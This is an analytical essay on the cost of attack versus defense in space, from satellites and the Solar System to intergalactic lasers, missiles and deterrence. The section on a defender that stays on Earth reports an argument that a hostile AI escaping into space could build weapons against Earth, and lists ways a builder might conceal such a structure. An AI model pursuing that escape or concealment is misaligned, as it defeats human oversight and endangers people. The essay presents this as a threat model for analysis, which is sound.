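The first model is a ground invasion. The defender doesn't know which points on its border will be attacked, so it spreads its forces evenly across all of them. The attacker concentrates its forces at a few points, though crowding limits how many can fit at each. The paper's example has ten points, and an attacker needs a 2-to-1 advantage at a point to break through. The table counts forces in units of the most that can fit at one point.

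| Size of each side's force | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | 0 |

When each side has one unit of troops, the attacker puts it all at one point, where the defender has only a tenth of a unit. As both forces grow, more attackers get through at first. But once the defender has half a unit at every point, no attacker can fit enough troops into any one point to win.

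The defender in this model needs five units to be sure of stopping one attacker, so *k* is 5. A defending soldier is worth two attackers in a fight, so half a unit per attacker is enough at any one place, but the defender has to cover ten places and the attacker only one. Similarly, if a rival can choose which star to strike, defending holdings spread over many stars can take a lot of resources even when defending each star takes few.

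But five units are enough against an attacker of any size, because only one unit fits at each point. The need rises with the rival's force at first, then becomes fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the level at which a defender has covered everything "defensive saturation".

France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but, partly because of the cost, did not extend it along the border with Belgium, and Germany went around it in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. In 1944 the Allies used deception to make Germany spread its forces over many possible landing sites. Germany could have defended all those sites more easily if both sides had had much larger forces. If both forces had been much smaller, the Allies might not have been able to land enough troops to achieve their aims.

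#### Software flaws

The second model covers "zero days", which are software flaws that an attacker knows about but the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side finds some at random. If each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average, because the defender has probably found a different one. The average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight. Once the defender has found all ten, the attacker has none, no matter how much it searches.

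This model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. A defender that keeps writing new software has to keep searching, and reaches saturation only if it finds flaws faster than it creates them.

#### When the pattern holds

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are sufficient for growth to help first the attacker and then the defender:

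- Full coverage of a point makes an attack there fail.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point with a gap.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at even one point and fails if it fails at all of them.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. A defender would need to surround its ship with an almost solid wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Without one, some missiles always get through, and more get through as both sides fire more.

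Under their missile formula, the need grows even faster than the attack. Suppose that each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of stopping its missile, that a missile that gets past them all has a 50 percent chance of hitting the ship, and that the defender wants fewer than 0.1 expected hits. The defender then needs 60 interceptors against 10 missiles, 900 against 100, and 13,000 against 1,000. With more missiles, the defender has to stop each one more reliably, so *k*, the number of interceptors per missile, rises from 6 to 9 to 13.

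Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is more plausible for drone swarms than for missiles, though far from certain, because defensive drones could hover around the target, coordinate closely and deal with several attackers in turn.

If a small holder could reach saturation, a fixed share might keep it safe beside a much larger holder. The invasion and software models are the best reason to think that some needs level off, but they describe a single round of fighting. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding more rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, though they haven't explored this in depth, and they mostly compare sides that grow together. A rival with a thousand times the resources could attack repeatedly, and the defender would have to replace its losses each time, so its need would again grow in proportion to what the rival holds. Saturation also takes more resources when there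 are more points to cover, so the need grows as the owner's holdings spread.

### Can anyone measure *k*?

All these calculations need a value for *k*, and some people doubt that one exists. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether there is any meaningful balance of technological, geographical and human factors that substantially affects how likely and severe wars are. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable. Estimates of what offensive cyber operations cost also differ by a factor of a million.

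An essay in the newsletter The Course Correct uses invented countries to show why a single figure can mislead. Suppose an attacker must spend three times as much to seize half of a mountainous country as the country spends to defend that half. The same attacker might only have to match the defender's spending to seize the whole country, because the defenders would be spread too thin. So *k* is a third for the first aim and 1 for the second.

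Any two countries also have two balances between them, one for each direction of attack. In the essay, the mountainous country can attack its neighbor for a sixth of what the neighbor must spend on defense, so *k* is 6 for the neighbor. For the mountainous country, *k* is a third. The essay multiplies the two balances to find whether the pair as a whole favors attack, and concludes that it does. Richardson's model gives the same answer, since the product of the two values of *k* is 2, above the limit of 1. If the neighbor builds fortifications that bring its own *k* down to 1, the product falls to a third and the race can settle.

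Improving one balance can make another worse. In the same story, a third country has secretly stockpiled a highly contagious biological weapon, but hasn't used it because the disease might spread back to its own people. The new fortifications would keep the disease in, making this attack more attractive. Someone who measured *k* only for armored invasions would miss this effect and recommend the fortifications.

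These are good objections to a single number for a whole era or type of technology, but they are weaker against a number for one attack, with one aim, between two named parties. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance this narrowly, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory compared with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. A recipient of space resources can list the attacks it fears and estimate a cost ratio for each. It then has to meet the security need that each attack creates, and averaging those needs would hide the worst one.

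How often attacks succeed and how many people die in war both depend on how each side responded to the weapons of the time, including how much it spent and which wars it avoided, so neither can replace this calculation. The rate of death in war shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, despite huge changes in weapons, and some people infer from this that the balance between attack and defense is very stable. But the rate would look much the same if defense had become ten times as expensive and everyone had paid for it.

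The closer the parties are to a runaway race, the more precisely they need to know *k*. If two equal parties think *k* is 0.1 and it is really 0.2, each needs 1.25*a* instead of the 1.11*a* it expected, which is a manageable difference. If they think *k* is 0.9, each plans for 10*a*, but it will need 100*a* if *k* is really 0.99, and no amount will be enough if *k* is really 1.01.

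## Compare the cost of attack and defense inside the Solar System

The first period of expansion is probably the most dangerous, because everyone is still close together. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach Earth and four hours to reach Neptune, while light from the nearest other star takes more than four years. An attacker in the Solar System could fire a laser, see what it had hit and fire again within a day. It could also use much of its resources against a single target, so the deliverable fraction, *f*, is likely to be high. Defenders have few places to hide, since planets and large asteroids follow predictable orbits.

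Holdings can also become unequal very quickly. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, some two billion times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A party that collected a thousandth of the Sun's output would have two million times as much power as a rival that used all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### How a short lead could become permanent

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could claim unowned resources in the Solar System. The extra energy would let it outgrow its rivals and dominate them without any military action. On Earth, a country that falls behind can often catch up by copying the leader's technology, but copying wouldn't help if the leader had already taken the sunlight and the asteroids.

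MacAskill describes current US policy as very permissive toward private companies that extract resources in space. He thinks the relevant parties don't seriously discuss how to govern expansion because they consider rapid expansion extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

Latecomers could even lose sunlight they were already using. Solar collectors built closer to the Sun would shade those farther out. Others could respond by moving their collectors closer still, until the heat ruined the equipment. A rule against seizing or damaging a recipient's collectors wouldn't prevent this shading.

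One model divides the competition for control of the long-term future into three stages. In the first, rivals try to control Earth, using AI and machines that can copy themselves. If nobody wins, they compete for the Sun's energy by building Dyson swarms, huge numbers of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If nobody wins that contest, they race to other stars. The model's proponent guesses that the first stage will contribute about 70 percent to the outcome, the second about 30 percent, and the third almost nothing.

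The proponent isn't sure that the second stage, in space, adds much. One critic points out that Earth has room for so much growth that one side might become dominant before anyone builds much in space. The winner could then decide who launches what, and the race for the Sun wouldn't change who is dominant. A fair division of the Solar System is worth little to people already at someone's mercy on Earth. The space stage matters most if several powers of similar strength remain after transformative AI arrives.

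The size of a lead then depends on how fast machines in space can build more machines. Armstrong and Sandberg's 2013 plan for turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm takes 31 years, and builders mine 99 percent of the material in the last four. The model's proponent calculates that even a small head start could leave the first builder with about five times as much energy as the second after some 36 years. Faster machines would shorten this timetable. If a colony of a billion kilograms doubled its mass every month, it would reach the mass of Mercury in about four years.

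Another critic thinks large leads are unlikely because, if a one-year delay would be decisive, no faction with the technology would wait a year. This is a good reason to expect a race, but the race might not be close, because the factions might get the technology at different times.

### How far behind a defender can fall

Suppose the defense ratio, *k*, is 0.01, the defender uses all its resources for defense, and the rival can use all of its own to attack. The defender can then hold out until the rival has 100 times as many resources. If the two start out equal, the rival reaches that point after its resources have gone through about 6.6 more doublings than the defender's.

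| *k* | Lead at which the defender falls | Extra doublings the rival needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any lead | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million times | 20 |
| 1 in 2 billion | 2 billion times | 31 |

If the defender didn't grow, a rival that doubled every year would overwhelm it in less than seven years. A rival that doubled every month would need less than seven months. If defense took a tenth of the resources, the rival would need only 3.3 more doublings, so even a large improvement in *k* might delay defeat by only a few months.

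A real defender would probably fall sooner, because it also needs resources for other things. If it spent half its resources on defense, a rival with 50 times its resources could defeat it, which is one doubling earlier. Resources spent on defense also can't go into new collectors, so a party that spends heavily on defense now will have less later than one that spends on growth.

Many leads in resources are harmless, however. If *k* is 0.01, a defender can withstand a rival five times as rich by spending 5 percent of its own resources, but if *k* is 4, it would need 20 times the resources it has. Even with a low *k*, the defender is vulnerable if it starts much later or grows more slowly, or if growth speeds up with size, because the larger party then pulls further ahead.

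### A defender that stays on Earth

One argument from online discussions of AI safety is that defensive AI systems might remain on Earth because the companies, police forces and armies that control them have no mandate or wish to settle space. A hostile AI that escaped into space would have no such limits. It could build a laser with a beam wider than Earth, or steer an asteroid into the planet. On this argument, defenders must therefore use enough resources to defeat any weapon that someone could build from the resources they leave unused.

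The numbers support this worry. Suppose the defenders can use all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and *k* is 0.01. A rival would then need 100 times as much power to defeat them, which is only one twenty-millionth of the Sun's output. To withstand a rival that used the Sun's entire output, they would need a *k* of about one in two billion.

One reply is that large structures in space are easy to wreck. A tiny piece of debris can destroy a satellite, and a thin, very wide mirror for focusing a laser might collapse after a single hit. An AI on Earth could launch a projectile for much less than the laser cost to build, so it would have the advantage until its rival became much richer.

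The defense works only if the defenders notice the structure in time. The proponent of the three-stage model suggests that a builder could hide it by posing as an asteroid-mining company, working on the far side of the Sun, or turning thin panels edge-on to telescopes on Earth, but gives concealment only about a 20 percent chance of working, and not for long. A skeptic adds that building the necessary industry in the near future would take a research effort larger than the Apollo program, and that effort would be hard to hide.

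The defenders also have to reach the structure. At 100 kilometers a second, a projectile from Earth would take about 17 days to cover the distance to the Sun and more than a year to reach Neptune. A rival that doubled every month could grow several thousandfold in that year and use the time to move its equipment or intercept the projectile.

Easy sabotage also gives both sides a reason to strike first. A party on Earth that sees a rival's swarm starting to grow knows that an attack will be harder next year. The rival knows this too, and might attack Earth to protect its collectors. Even a rival that only wanted electricity would be in danger, because a power station in its early stages could look like a weapon. The ability to wreck young structures might deter anyone from building without the others' consent, but it might also lead to war.

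### What satellites show

Earth orbit is the best place to look for evidence, since several countries have tested weapons against satellites there. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, US Space Force officer Goodman argues that attackers have a growing advantage. Destroying or jamming a satellite costs much less than building one. Cheaper launches and refueling in orbit make weapons more mobile, while better tracking makes satellites harder to hide.

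In 2008, the United States spent $40 million to $60 million to shoot down one of its own satellites, which was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. By Goodman's conservative estimate, the attack cost a quarter as much as the target. The 24 satellites needed to run GPS would cost about $11.9 billion at current prices, but a $420 radio can jam the GPS signal to a nearby drone. A jammer that works at military ranges typically costs tens of thousands of dollars. Comparing the price of a jammer with that of all 24 satellites overstates the attacker's advantage, though, because a jammer affects only one region and leaves the satellites intact.

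Goodman uses "offense dominant" to mean that attack is easier than usual, even if it is still harder than defense. This is a weaker claim than *k* being above 1. He treats the spread of anti-satellite weapons as evidence that states agree with him, since they would otherwise put more into protection. But states might buy these weapons even at a poor cost ratio if they badly wanted to blind an enemy's army.

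Kleitz (2025) argues in *In Defense of Space Offense* that space is too transparent and remote for defenders to hide, fortify their positions and draw on nearby supplies, as they usually can on Earth. The best defense would then be a "parallel offensive", an immediate, coordinated counterattack. Kleitz admits that an advantage for attackers could encourage first strikes, though he thinks deterrence and arms control could reduce the danger. If defense means counterattack, it is also hard to arm for defense without alarming a neighbor.

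Others think that very large satellite constellations favor the defender. In *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain*, Van Son estimates that each satellite in Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, costs $1.84 million to build and launch, while an anti-satellite missile of the kind used in 2008 costs $9.5 million. The attacker would spend about five times what the target was worth, and users on the ground would connect to another satellite.

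Goodman and Van Son reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon partly because Goodman counts the cost of the whole 2008 operation, while Van Son counts only the missile. The table applies both costs to both targets, using $50 million for the operation and a satellite value of $200 million, which fits Goodman's ratio. It assumes the only defense is to replace what the attacker destroys, so *k* is the replacement cost divided by the cost of the attack.

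| Target | Cost to replace | *k* if the attack costs $9.5 million | *k* if the attack costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite shot down in 2008 | $200 million | 21 | 4 |
| One Starlink satellite | $1.84 million | 0.19 | 0.04 |

At either price, *k* is about a hundred times as high for the large satellite as for the small one. Whether the owner uses large or small satellites therefore matters more here than which price is right. Van Son accepts that there is no cost-effective way to protect a single satellite, and Goodman thinks that technical limits will keep some military missions from moving to large constellations. Experts quoted by Cook (2026), in *How China’s space weapons could threaten America*, say that losing one Starlink satellite would do little harm, but that losing one of America's few advanced spy satellites could be much more serious.

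Having many satellites helps the defender less against an attack that hits many of them at once. The US Defense Intelligence Agency thinks a nuclear weapon that Russia is developing for use in orbit could quickly disable or degrade thousands of satellites, according to David (2026), in *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*. At Van Son's prices, 3,000 Starlink satellites cost about $5.5 billion, so a weapon that destroyed them all could cost billions of dollars and still cost less than its targets.

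An attacker might not need to destroy any satellites to disrupt the service they provide. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) describes how Iran briefly cut its population off from the internet in January 2026 by feeding false location signals to Starlink terminals on the ground. Having thousands of satellites didn't help, because all the terminals had the same weakness. Engineers fixed it quickly, which did more for the defense than extra satellites would have.

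### Weapons in orbit in 2026

Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that are developing ways to attack or disrupt satellites. Their methods include missiles fired from the ground, satellites that approach other satellites, jammers, lasers and cyberattacks. Countries at war have so far used only methods that leave satellites intact.

In September 2026 the United States became the first country to acknowledge that it has weapons in orbit, according to *U.S. Admits It Has Weapons In Orbit* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) and other news reports. *The New Logic Of Space Warfare* (Joshi) reports that it hasn't said what they are. In late October, China tested part of a weapon that could attack other satellites, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report cited by Cook. The test doesn't seem to have hit anything or created debris.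 *U.S. Intel Warns China's Space-Based Directed Energy Weapons Could Soon Threaten Satellites* (Altman, 2026) reports a Defense Intelligence Agency warning that China could have lasers or other directed-energy weapons in orbit by the end of the decade.

Much of the new equipment could serve either attack or defense. Samson and Brett list four countries that want "bodyguard" satellites, which could approach an enemy's satellite as easily as protect a friendly one. Two Chinese satellites docked repeatedly in 2025, probably to test refueling, but a satellite that can dock with a willing partner might also be able to grab an unwilling one. The United States has awarded contracts for orbital interceptors to shoot down missiles. In *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), a panel discussion at the Washington research institute CSIS, Samson warns that the interceptors could "point up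 as well as point down". If Goodman and Kleitz are right about the attacker's advantage, Earth orbit is close to the most dangerous of Jervis's four cases.

Samson thinks fear of debris has helped to deter destructive attacks, because the attacker needs the same orbits. Four countries have tested such attacks, creating 6,904 cataloged pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. But this fear restrains some countries more than others. Clayton Swope, another panelist, worries most about Russia, which has less invested in space and might be willing to ruin it for everyone.

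### What carries over to larger scales

The comparison between Starlink and spy satellites probably applies to the whole Solar System. A swarm of small, separate collectors is like Starlink, while a giant laser, factory or space habitat is like a spy satellite. A recipient can lower its *k* by spreading its holdings among many cheap units, as long as a single weapon or software flaw can't disable them all. It also has to protect whatever makes the replacements. SpaceX builds its satellites on Earth, where anti-satellite weapons can't reach the factories, but a war across the Solar System would endanger factories too.

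Kleitz's point about supplies may not always apply. Satellites today depend on equipment from Earth, but a settlement that mined a nearby asteroid would have its supplies at hand, and the attacker would have to send weapons from farther away. Goodman accepts that greater distances normally favor the defender. In the Solar System, distance would help more against projectiles, which could take weeks to arrive, than against lasers. A laser beam travels as fast as any signal that could warn of it, so the defender would get no warning unless it had seen the attacker preparing.

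Fear of damaging their own collectors with debris would probably restrain attackers less around the Sun than in low Earth orbit, at least until the swarms became crowded. A sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance has more than 400 million times the area of one in low Earth orbit, so wreckage would spread much more thinly.

We also can't learn from Earth orbit what happens when one side has a hundred or a million times the other's resources. The United States, China and Russia are unequal, but each can destroy the others' satellites and deter attacks on its own by threatening to retaliate on Earth. A small settlement beside a much richer rival might have no comparable threat to make.

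People often mistakenly judge this early period by results about mature galaxies. Defenders may do well when an attack has to cross many light-years and the target has had centuries to prepare. The proponent of the three-stage model expects distance to favor defenders once star systems have Dyson swarms, but expects attackers to have a large advantage for roughly the first two decades after settlers arrive in a system. A proposal makes this mistake if it cites the safety of distant galaxies without saying how to protect people before the ships leave.

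A recipient promised a distant galaxy still has to get there. According to the three-stage model, a party that dominated the Sun's energy could prevent others from leaving. If a ship relied on lasers to speed up and slow down, the dominant party could block the beam near the end of the trip, and the ship would fly past its destination.

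## Compare the cost of attack and defense between stars and galaxies

Recipients who get safely out of the Solar System will have neighbors much farther away, and many people expect that distance to protect them. Rob Wiblin argues this in a 2026 video for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a hypothetical war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away. Millidge concludes that the attacker would use far more energy than the defender, and almost certainly more than it could gain by winning.

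The analysis allows only known physics, so nothing travels faster than light. It assumes that each side controls the energy of a whole galaxy and has already invented every useful weapon, and that the defender expects an attack and has had a long time to prepare. It leaves out cyberattacks, persuasion and alliances. The result therefore applies to rivals who are equally powerful and equally wary, and does not cover a small power beside a large one.

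### Lasers

A laser attack would also come without warning at these distances. According to Wiblin, the combined lasers of a galaxy might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a planet-sized target in the next galaxy and destroy Earth in a few microseconds. But pulling Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so at that power the beam would need about two milliseconds, which is still too short for anyone on Earth to notice.

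The laser is hard to aim between galaxies. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can predict where a star will be by then, but not where a target that changes course at random will be.

The beam also spreads as it travels. The radius of the spot it makes is about 1.22 times the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the mirror. Millidge assumes that mirrors thousands of kilometers wide could focus on a spot a few hundred kilometers across. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an unsigned online critique, correctly objects that they couldn't, though its own figure for the mirror is at least a thousand times too large. At a wavelength of one micron, a beam from a 1,000-kilometer mirror in Andromeda would spread to a radius of about 30 million kilometers. Keeping the radius to 300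 kilometers would take a mirror about 100 million kilometers wide, two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun.

Fixed targets are still vulnerable after this correction. Earth would catch only about one part in 20 million of the wider beam, but a 10³⁵-watt beam would still deliver enough energy to pull the planet apart in about half a day. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) concludes that beams are effective weapons between stars but not between galaxies. However, it overestimates the width of the beam from a one-kilometer mirror by a factor of a thousand, and so underestimates its intensity by a factor of a million. Its argument against using the jets of giant black holes is better. A jet one degree wide would be about 44,000 light-years across by the time it reached us from Andromeda. Even a jet as powerful as the one in the galaxy M87 would then be less than a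 ten-millionth as intense as sunlight on Earth.

Moving targets are much safer. A habitat that changed its speed by 10 meters a second could be 1.6 trillion kilometers from its expected position after five million years, more than 50,000 times the beam's spread. The attacker could widen the beam to cover everywhere the habitat might be, but the full 10³⁵ watts would be only about nine times as bright there as sunlight is on Earth. The attacker would also have to do this for every habitat, and there might be billions.

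### Missiles close to the speed of light

A missile can carry sensors and steer toward its target. An attacker could launch it at a galaxy and have it select a target during the last tens of thousands of years of flight, so moving around protects a defender less against missiles than against lasers.

But missiles are slower than light, so a defender might see the launch before the missile arrives. The longest possible warning, in years, is the distance in light-years times (1/*v* − 1), where *v* is the missile's speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

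| Speed | Energy per kilogram | Longest warning from the nearest star | Longest warning from Andromeda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules | 4 years | 2.5 million years |
| 0.9 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules | Under 6 months | 280,000 years |
| 0.99 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules | 16 days | 25,000 years |
| 0.999 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ joules | 37 hours | 2,500 years |

A defender that misses the launch gets much less warning. *MAD with aliens* (Korhonen, 2013) roughly estimates that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect a simple probe traveling at 12 percent of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before impact. Unlike that probe, a weapon would be designed to hide, so the warning could be even shorter.

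Gas makes a fast missile harder to hide inside a galaxy than between galaxies. The *Force Projection* article puts the gas density inside a galaxy at about one particle per cubic centimeter, and ten million times lower between galaxies. At 0.9 of light speed, the gas inside a galaxy would heat each square meter of the missile's front with about 120 kilowatts. If the front radiated all that heat away, it would glow at about 1,200 kelvin, roughly as hot as burning coals. Between galaxies it would stay near 20 kelvin and be very hard to see. *Radiation Hazard of Relativistic Interstellar Flight* adds that the gas would endanger the electronics of anything moving this fast, so a missile would need a shield in front of its sensors. According to the paper, such shielding is unlikely to be far beyond existing technology.

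#### What it costs to stop one

Wiblin points out that defenders can deflect a missile instead of destroying it. Space is so empty that a small sideways push will make it miss everything.

A missile with a mass of a billion kilograms, the same as a cube of water 100 meters wide, carries about 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules at 0.9 of light speed. It covers the last light-hour in 4,000 seconds. Giving it a sideways speed of 25 meters a second at the start of that stretch would make it miss by 100 kilometers. The momentum of light is its energy divided by the speed of light, so doing this with light pressure alone would take roughly 10¹⁹ joules, about a ten-millionth of the energy the attacker used for the launch. Boiling material off the missile's surface would give more push for the same energy.

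The attacker can make this ratio much worse for the defender:

- **Late detection.** If all the defender's sensors are at the target, light from the missile takes 3,600 seconds to reach them. Only 400 seconds are left by then, and the laser beam needs about half of those to get to the missile. The push has to be about 20 times as strong, which raises the cost to about two-millionths of the launch energy.
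- **Steering back.** The missile can cancel a push with its own engine. If a tenth of its mass is fuel and its exhaust leaves at 10 kilometers a second, it can change its speed by about 1 kilometer a second. Overcoming that takes about 40 times the original push, which is still a tiny part of the launch energy.
- **Dodging.** The missile can move about at random while staying on course to hit. A defender that fires as soon as it sees the missile is using a position more than an hour old by the time its beam arrives. It might have to light up a circle 100 kilometers in radius to hit something 100 meters wide. Together with late detection, this would take several times the launch energy, so the attacker would have the advantage.
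- **Decoys.** A thousand decoys weighing a thousand kilograms each would add only 0.1 percent to the attacker's costs. If the defender treated every one as a real missile, its costs would rise about a thousandfold. However, light decoys would give themselves away as soon as the defender pushed them, because they would move much more easily.

Defenders can counter dodging by putting lasers and sensors farther out. A station one light-second from the missile's path has a delay of about two seconds, in which a missile accelerating at 10 meters per second squared can stray at most 20 meters from its predicted path. Surrounding a star system with such coverage at a distance of one light-hour would take some 50 million stations, however rich the rival is. This is an example of the saturation that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, in which a defender has covered every way in. The saturation lasts until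 missiles arrive faster than the stations can handle them.

An attacker could also split the missile near the end of its flight into as many as a billion one-kilogram pieces, each with the energy of 28 megatons of TNT. The total push needed would be no greater, but the defender would have to find and aim at every piece.

The ten-millionth figure is therefore an energy ratio for one missile that the defender sees early and that doesn't dodge, not the defense ratio, *k*, for a war. A defender with outer stations could plausibly keep *k* far below 1, but without them *k* could be above 1 for the same missile.

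#### Faster missiles

Based on the table, attackers seem better off using faster missiles. Very close to the speed of light, ten times as much energy cuts the warning time about a hundredfold. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a vessel so fast that its signals arrive only 0.15 seconds before it does. By the paper's figures, each kilogram of that vessel would carry nearly 8,000 times as much energy as a kilogram of missile at 0.9 of light speed.

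Such a vessel can hardly steer, though. Because of time dilation, a year of flight lasts less than an hour on board, so an engine accelerating at 10 meters per second squared would move the vessel sideways by less than 50,000 kilometers in that year. After a year, a habitat that changed its speed by 10 meters per second would be more than 300,000 kilometers from where it would otherwise have been. Habitats that regularly changed course at random would therefore evade the fastest missiles, but planets would be easy targets. Slower missiles could follow a moving habitat, but it would have more warning.

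### Invasion ships

To capture a galaxy, an attacker has to land there and stay. Its ships have to slow down first, and Wiblin says their exhaust would make them visible for thousands of years. The defender would have all its industry nearby, while the attacker's supplies would have to cross millions of light-years.

Slowing down also takes a lot of fuel. Even a perfect rocket that turned all its fuel into light would need 3.4 kilograms to stop each kilogram of ship from 90% of light speed. A rocket with an exhaust speed of 10% of light speed would need about 2.5 million kilograms. Ships might instead brake with a magnetic sail, which uses drag from the thin gas in space and needs no fuel, but the drag would produce radiation that a defender might see.

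A single small probe could do more damage than a fleet if it landed unnoticed and built copies of itself. The copies could then attack from inside the galaxy, without million-year delays. A defender would therefore have to watch its whole territory as well as its borders, even while missiles and lasers were destroying its sensors.

### The price of being hard to hit

Wiblin advises the defender to stop living around stars. It should extract their hydrogen and share it among billions of mobile habitats, each with enough fuel for billions of years. It should build huge networks of telescopes, and spread dust along the likely approaches to slow missiles and make them visible. It also needs second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate severely after a surprise attack.

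This way of life has costs even if nobody ever attacks. Habitats are less efficient than collectors around a star, according to the analysis, and a mind spread over a large region thinks slowly because its parts must wait for one another's signals. Packing a mind into a small space makes it faster but easier to destroy. The habitats would also still be visible, because according to the unsigned critique they give off as much total waste heat as they would if they were close together. They are safer because the attacker's information about their locations is out of date.

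Under the usual proposals, recipients would get stars, which are the easiest targets. A recipient who turned their stars into moving habitats might be fairly safe, but one who wanted to live on a planet under a sun would have to rely on deterrence, or on neighbors never wanting to attack. "Keeping one's holdings" can therefore be a much harder standard to meet than staying alive.

### Neighboring stars are not neighboring galaxies

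Millidge expects defenders to have only a small advantage between neighboring stars. People often apply the intergalactic result at that scale, where most of its numbers are wrong. For example, they may cite Millidge's conclusion and then divide the Milky Way star by star.

A 1,000-kilometer mirror's beam would be about 50 kilometers wide at the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, compared with 30 million kilometers at Andromeda. The attacker's information would be 8.5 years old when the beam arrived, instead of five million years old. In 8.5 years, a habitat that changed its speed by 10 meters a second would end up only about 2.7 million kilometers from where the attacker expected it. An attacker using the full output of a Sun-like star could light up everywhere the habitat might be, about 12,000 times as brightly as sunlight on Earth. The habitat would need random speed changes of about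 a kilometer a second to reduce that to roughly the brightness of sunlight.

Missiles from a neighboring star also give months or days of warning instead of hundreds of thousands of years. A defender has to keep its stations ready all the time, because it can't wait until it sees a launch to build them. Allies would be too slow to help unless they lived closer than the attacker.

It therefore matters whether recipients share a galaxy. With Ord's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies, each of ten billion people could have two, and nobody would need to live next to a rival's star. Some would have to share a galaxy if the lower estimate of 4 billion is right, or if large numbers of AI systems also received shares.

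### Retaliation

A party that can't block every attack might still deter attackers. Korhonen applies the lessons of nuclear deterrence to a civilization that might attack another because it fears what the other could become. He writes mainly about aliens, but says the argument also covers colonies and their home worlds.

Fear is a plausible motive for attacking because anything that can travel between stars could be used as a weapon. A 1,000-kilogram probe at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 billion tons of TNT, about half of Korhonen's estimate for all the nuclear weapons on Earth. Similarly, some American planners in the early Cold War wanted to attack the Soviet Union because they expected a later war to be worse. Korhonen thinks the chance of retaliation was an important reason the United States didn't attack.

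In his model, an attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies every essential target, hits them hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoids provoking anyone else who could strike. If each of these four steps has an independent 95 percent chance of success, the attacker faces an 18.5 percent risk of punishment. At 90 percent each, the risk is 34 percent. Getting it below 1 percent would take about a 99.75 percent chance of success at every step.

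Old information makes such confidence hard to reach. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, Korhonen calculates that they would be about 200 light-years apart, so an attacker's information would be at least 400 years out of date when its weapons arrived. By then the victim might have sent out ships or built new habitats. A few survivors could also recover quickly. Korhonen says that 5,000 people growing by 1 percent a year would reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, which is still very short for an attacker hoping to end a threat forever.

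Retaliation between stars might also be less prone to accidents than it is on Earth. Missiles take years or centuries to arrive, so a victim that survives the first strike can take its time confirming who attacked, and nobody has to keep weapons ready to launch within minutes.

Deterrence helps small holders less. Korhonen suggests that a threat to destroy between 1 and 10 percent of what the attacker has would be enough to deter it. A small holder would therefore need to be able to destroy 10 to 100 star systems if its rival had 1,000 similar ones, and 10,000 to 100,000 if its rival had a million. The weapons it needs for deterrence grow in proportion to what its rival holds, just as the defenses it needs do when *k* and *f* stay the same. A rival that cared a lot about every star would be easier to deter.

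Korhonen also assumes that a civilization with no need to fear retaliation has little reason to attack, because space has plenty of resources for everyone. This assumption is less convincing once others have claimed everything within reach, or if the attacker wants unlimited resources. He accepts that his argument doesn't cover attacks motivated by ideology or hatred.

### How confident to be

In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said people often tell him they are confident that defense has the advantage in space. Their confidence surprises him, though he says he isn't an expert on the physics. If they are wrong, peaceful parties may have to keep building weapons to match rivals who only want to expand and have no interest in agreeing to stop.

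A commenter on Carlsmith's talk personally estimates that defense dominance is much more likely than not, perhaps 80 percent likely. Even if that is right, a recipient who wants a 99 percent chance of keeping its holdings can't rely on defense dominance alone. If defense dominance made those holdings perfectly safe, the recipient would still need a 95 percent chance of keeping them in the case where defense isn't dominant. The commenter also supports precautions while the question is open.

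The critique of Millidge's analysis goes too far in calling the result circular because the analysis assumes that the two sides are equal. Attack could still take fewer resources than defense between equal sides. But the assumption does obscure how much the result depends on each side's resources. As in the Solar System, even a very low *k* protects a defender only until its rivals can deliver enough to overcome its defenses.

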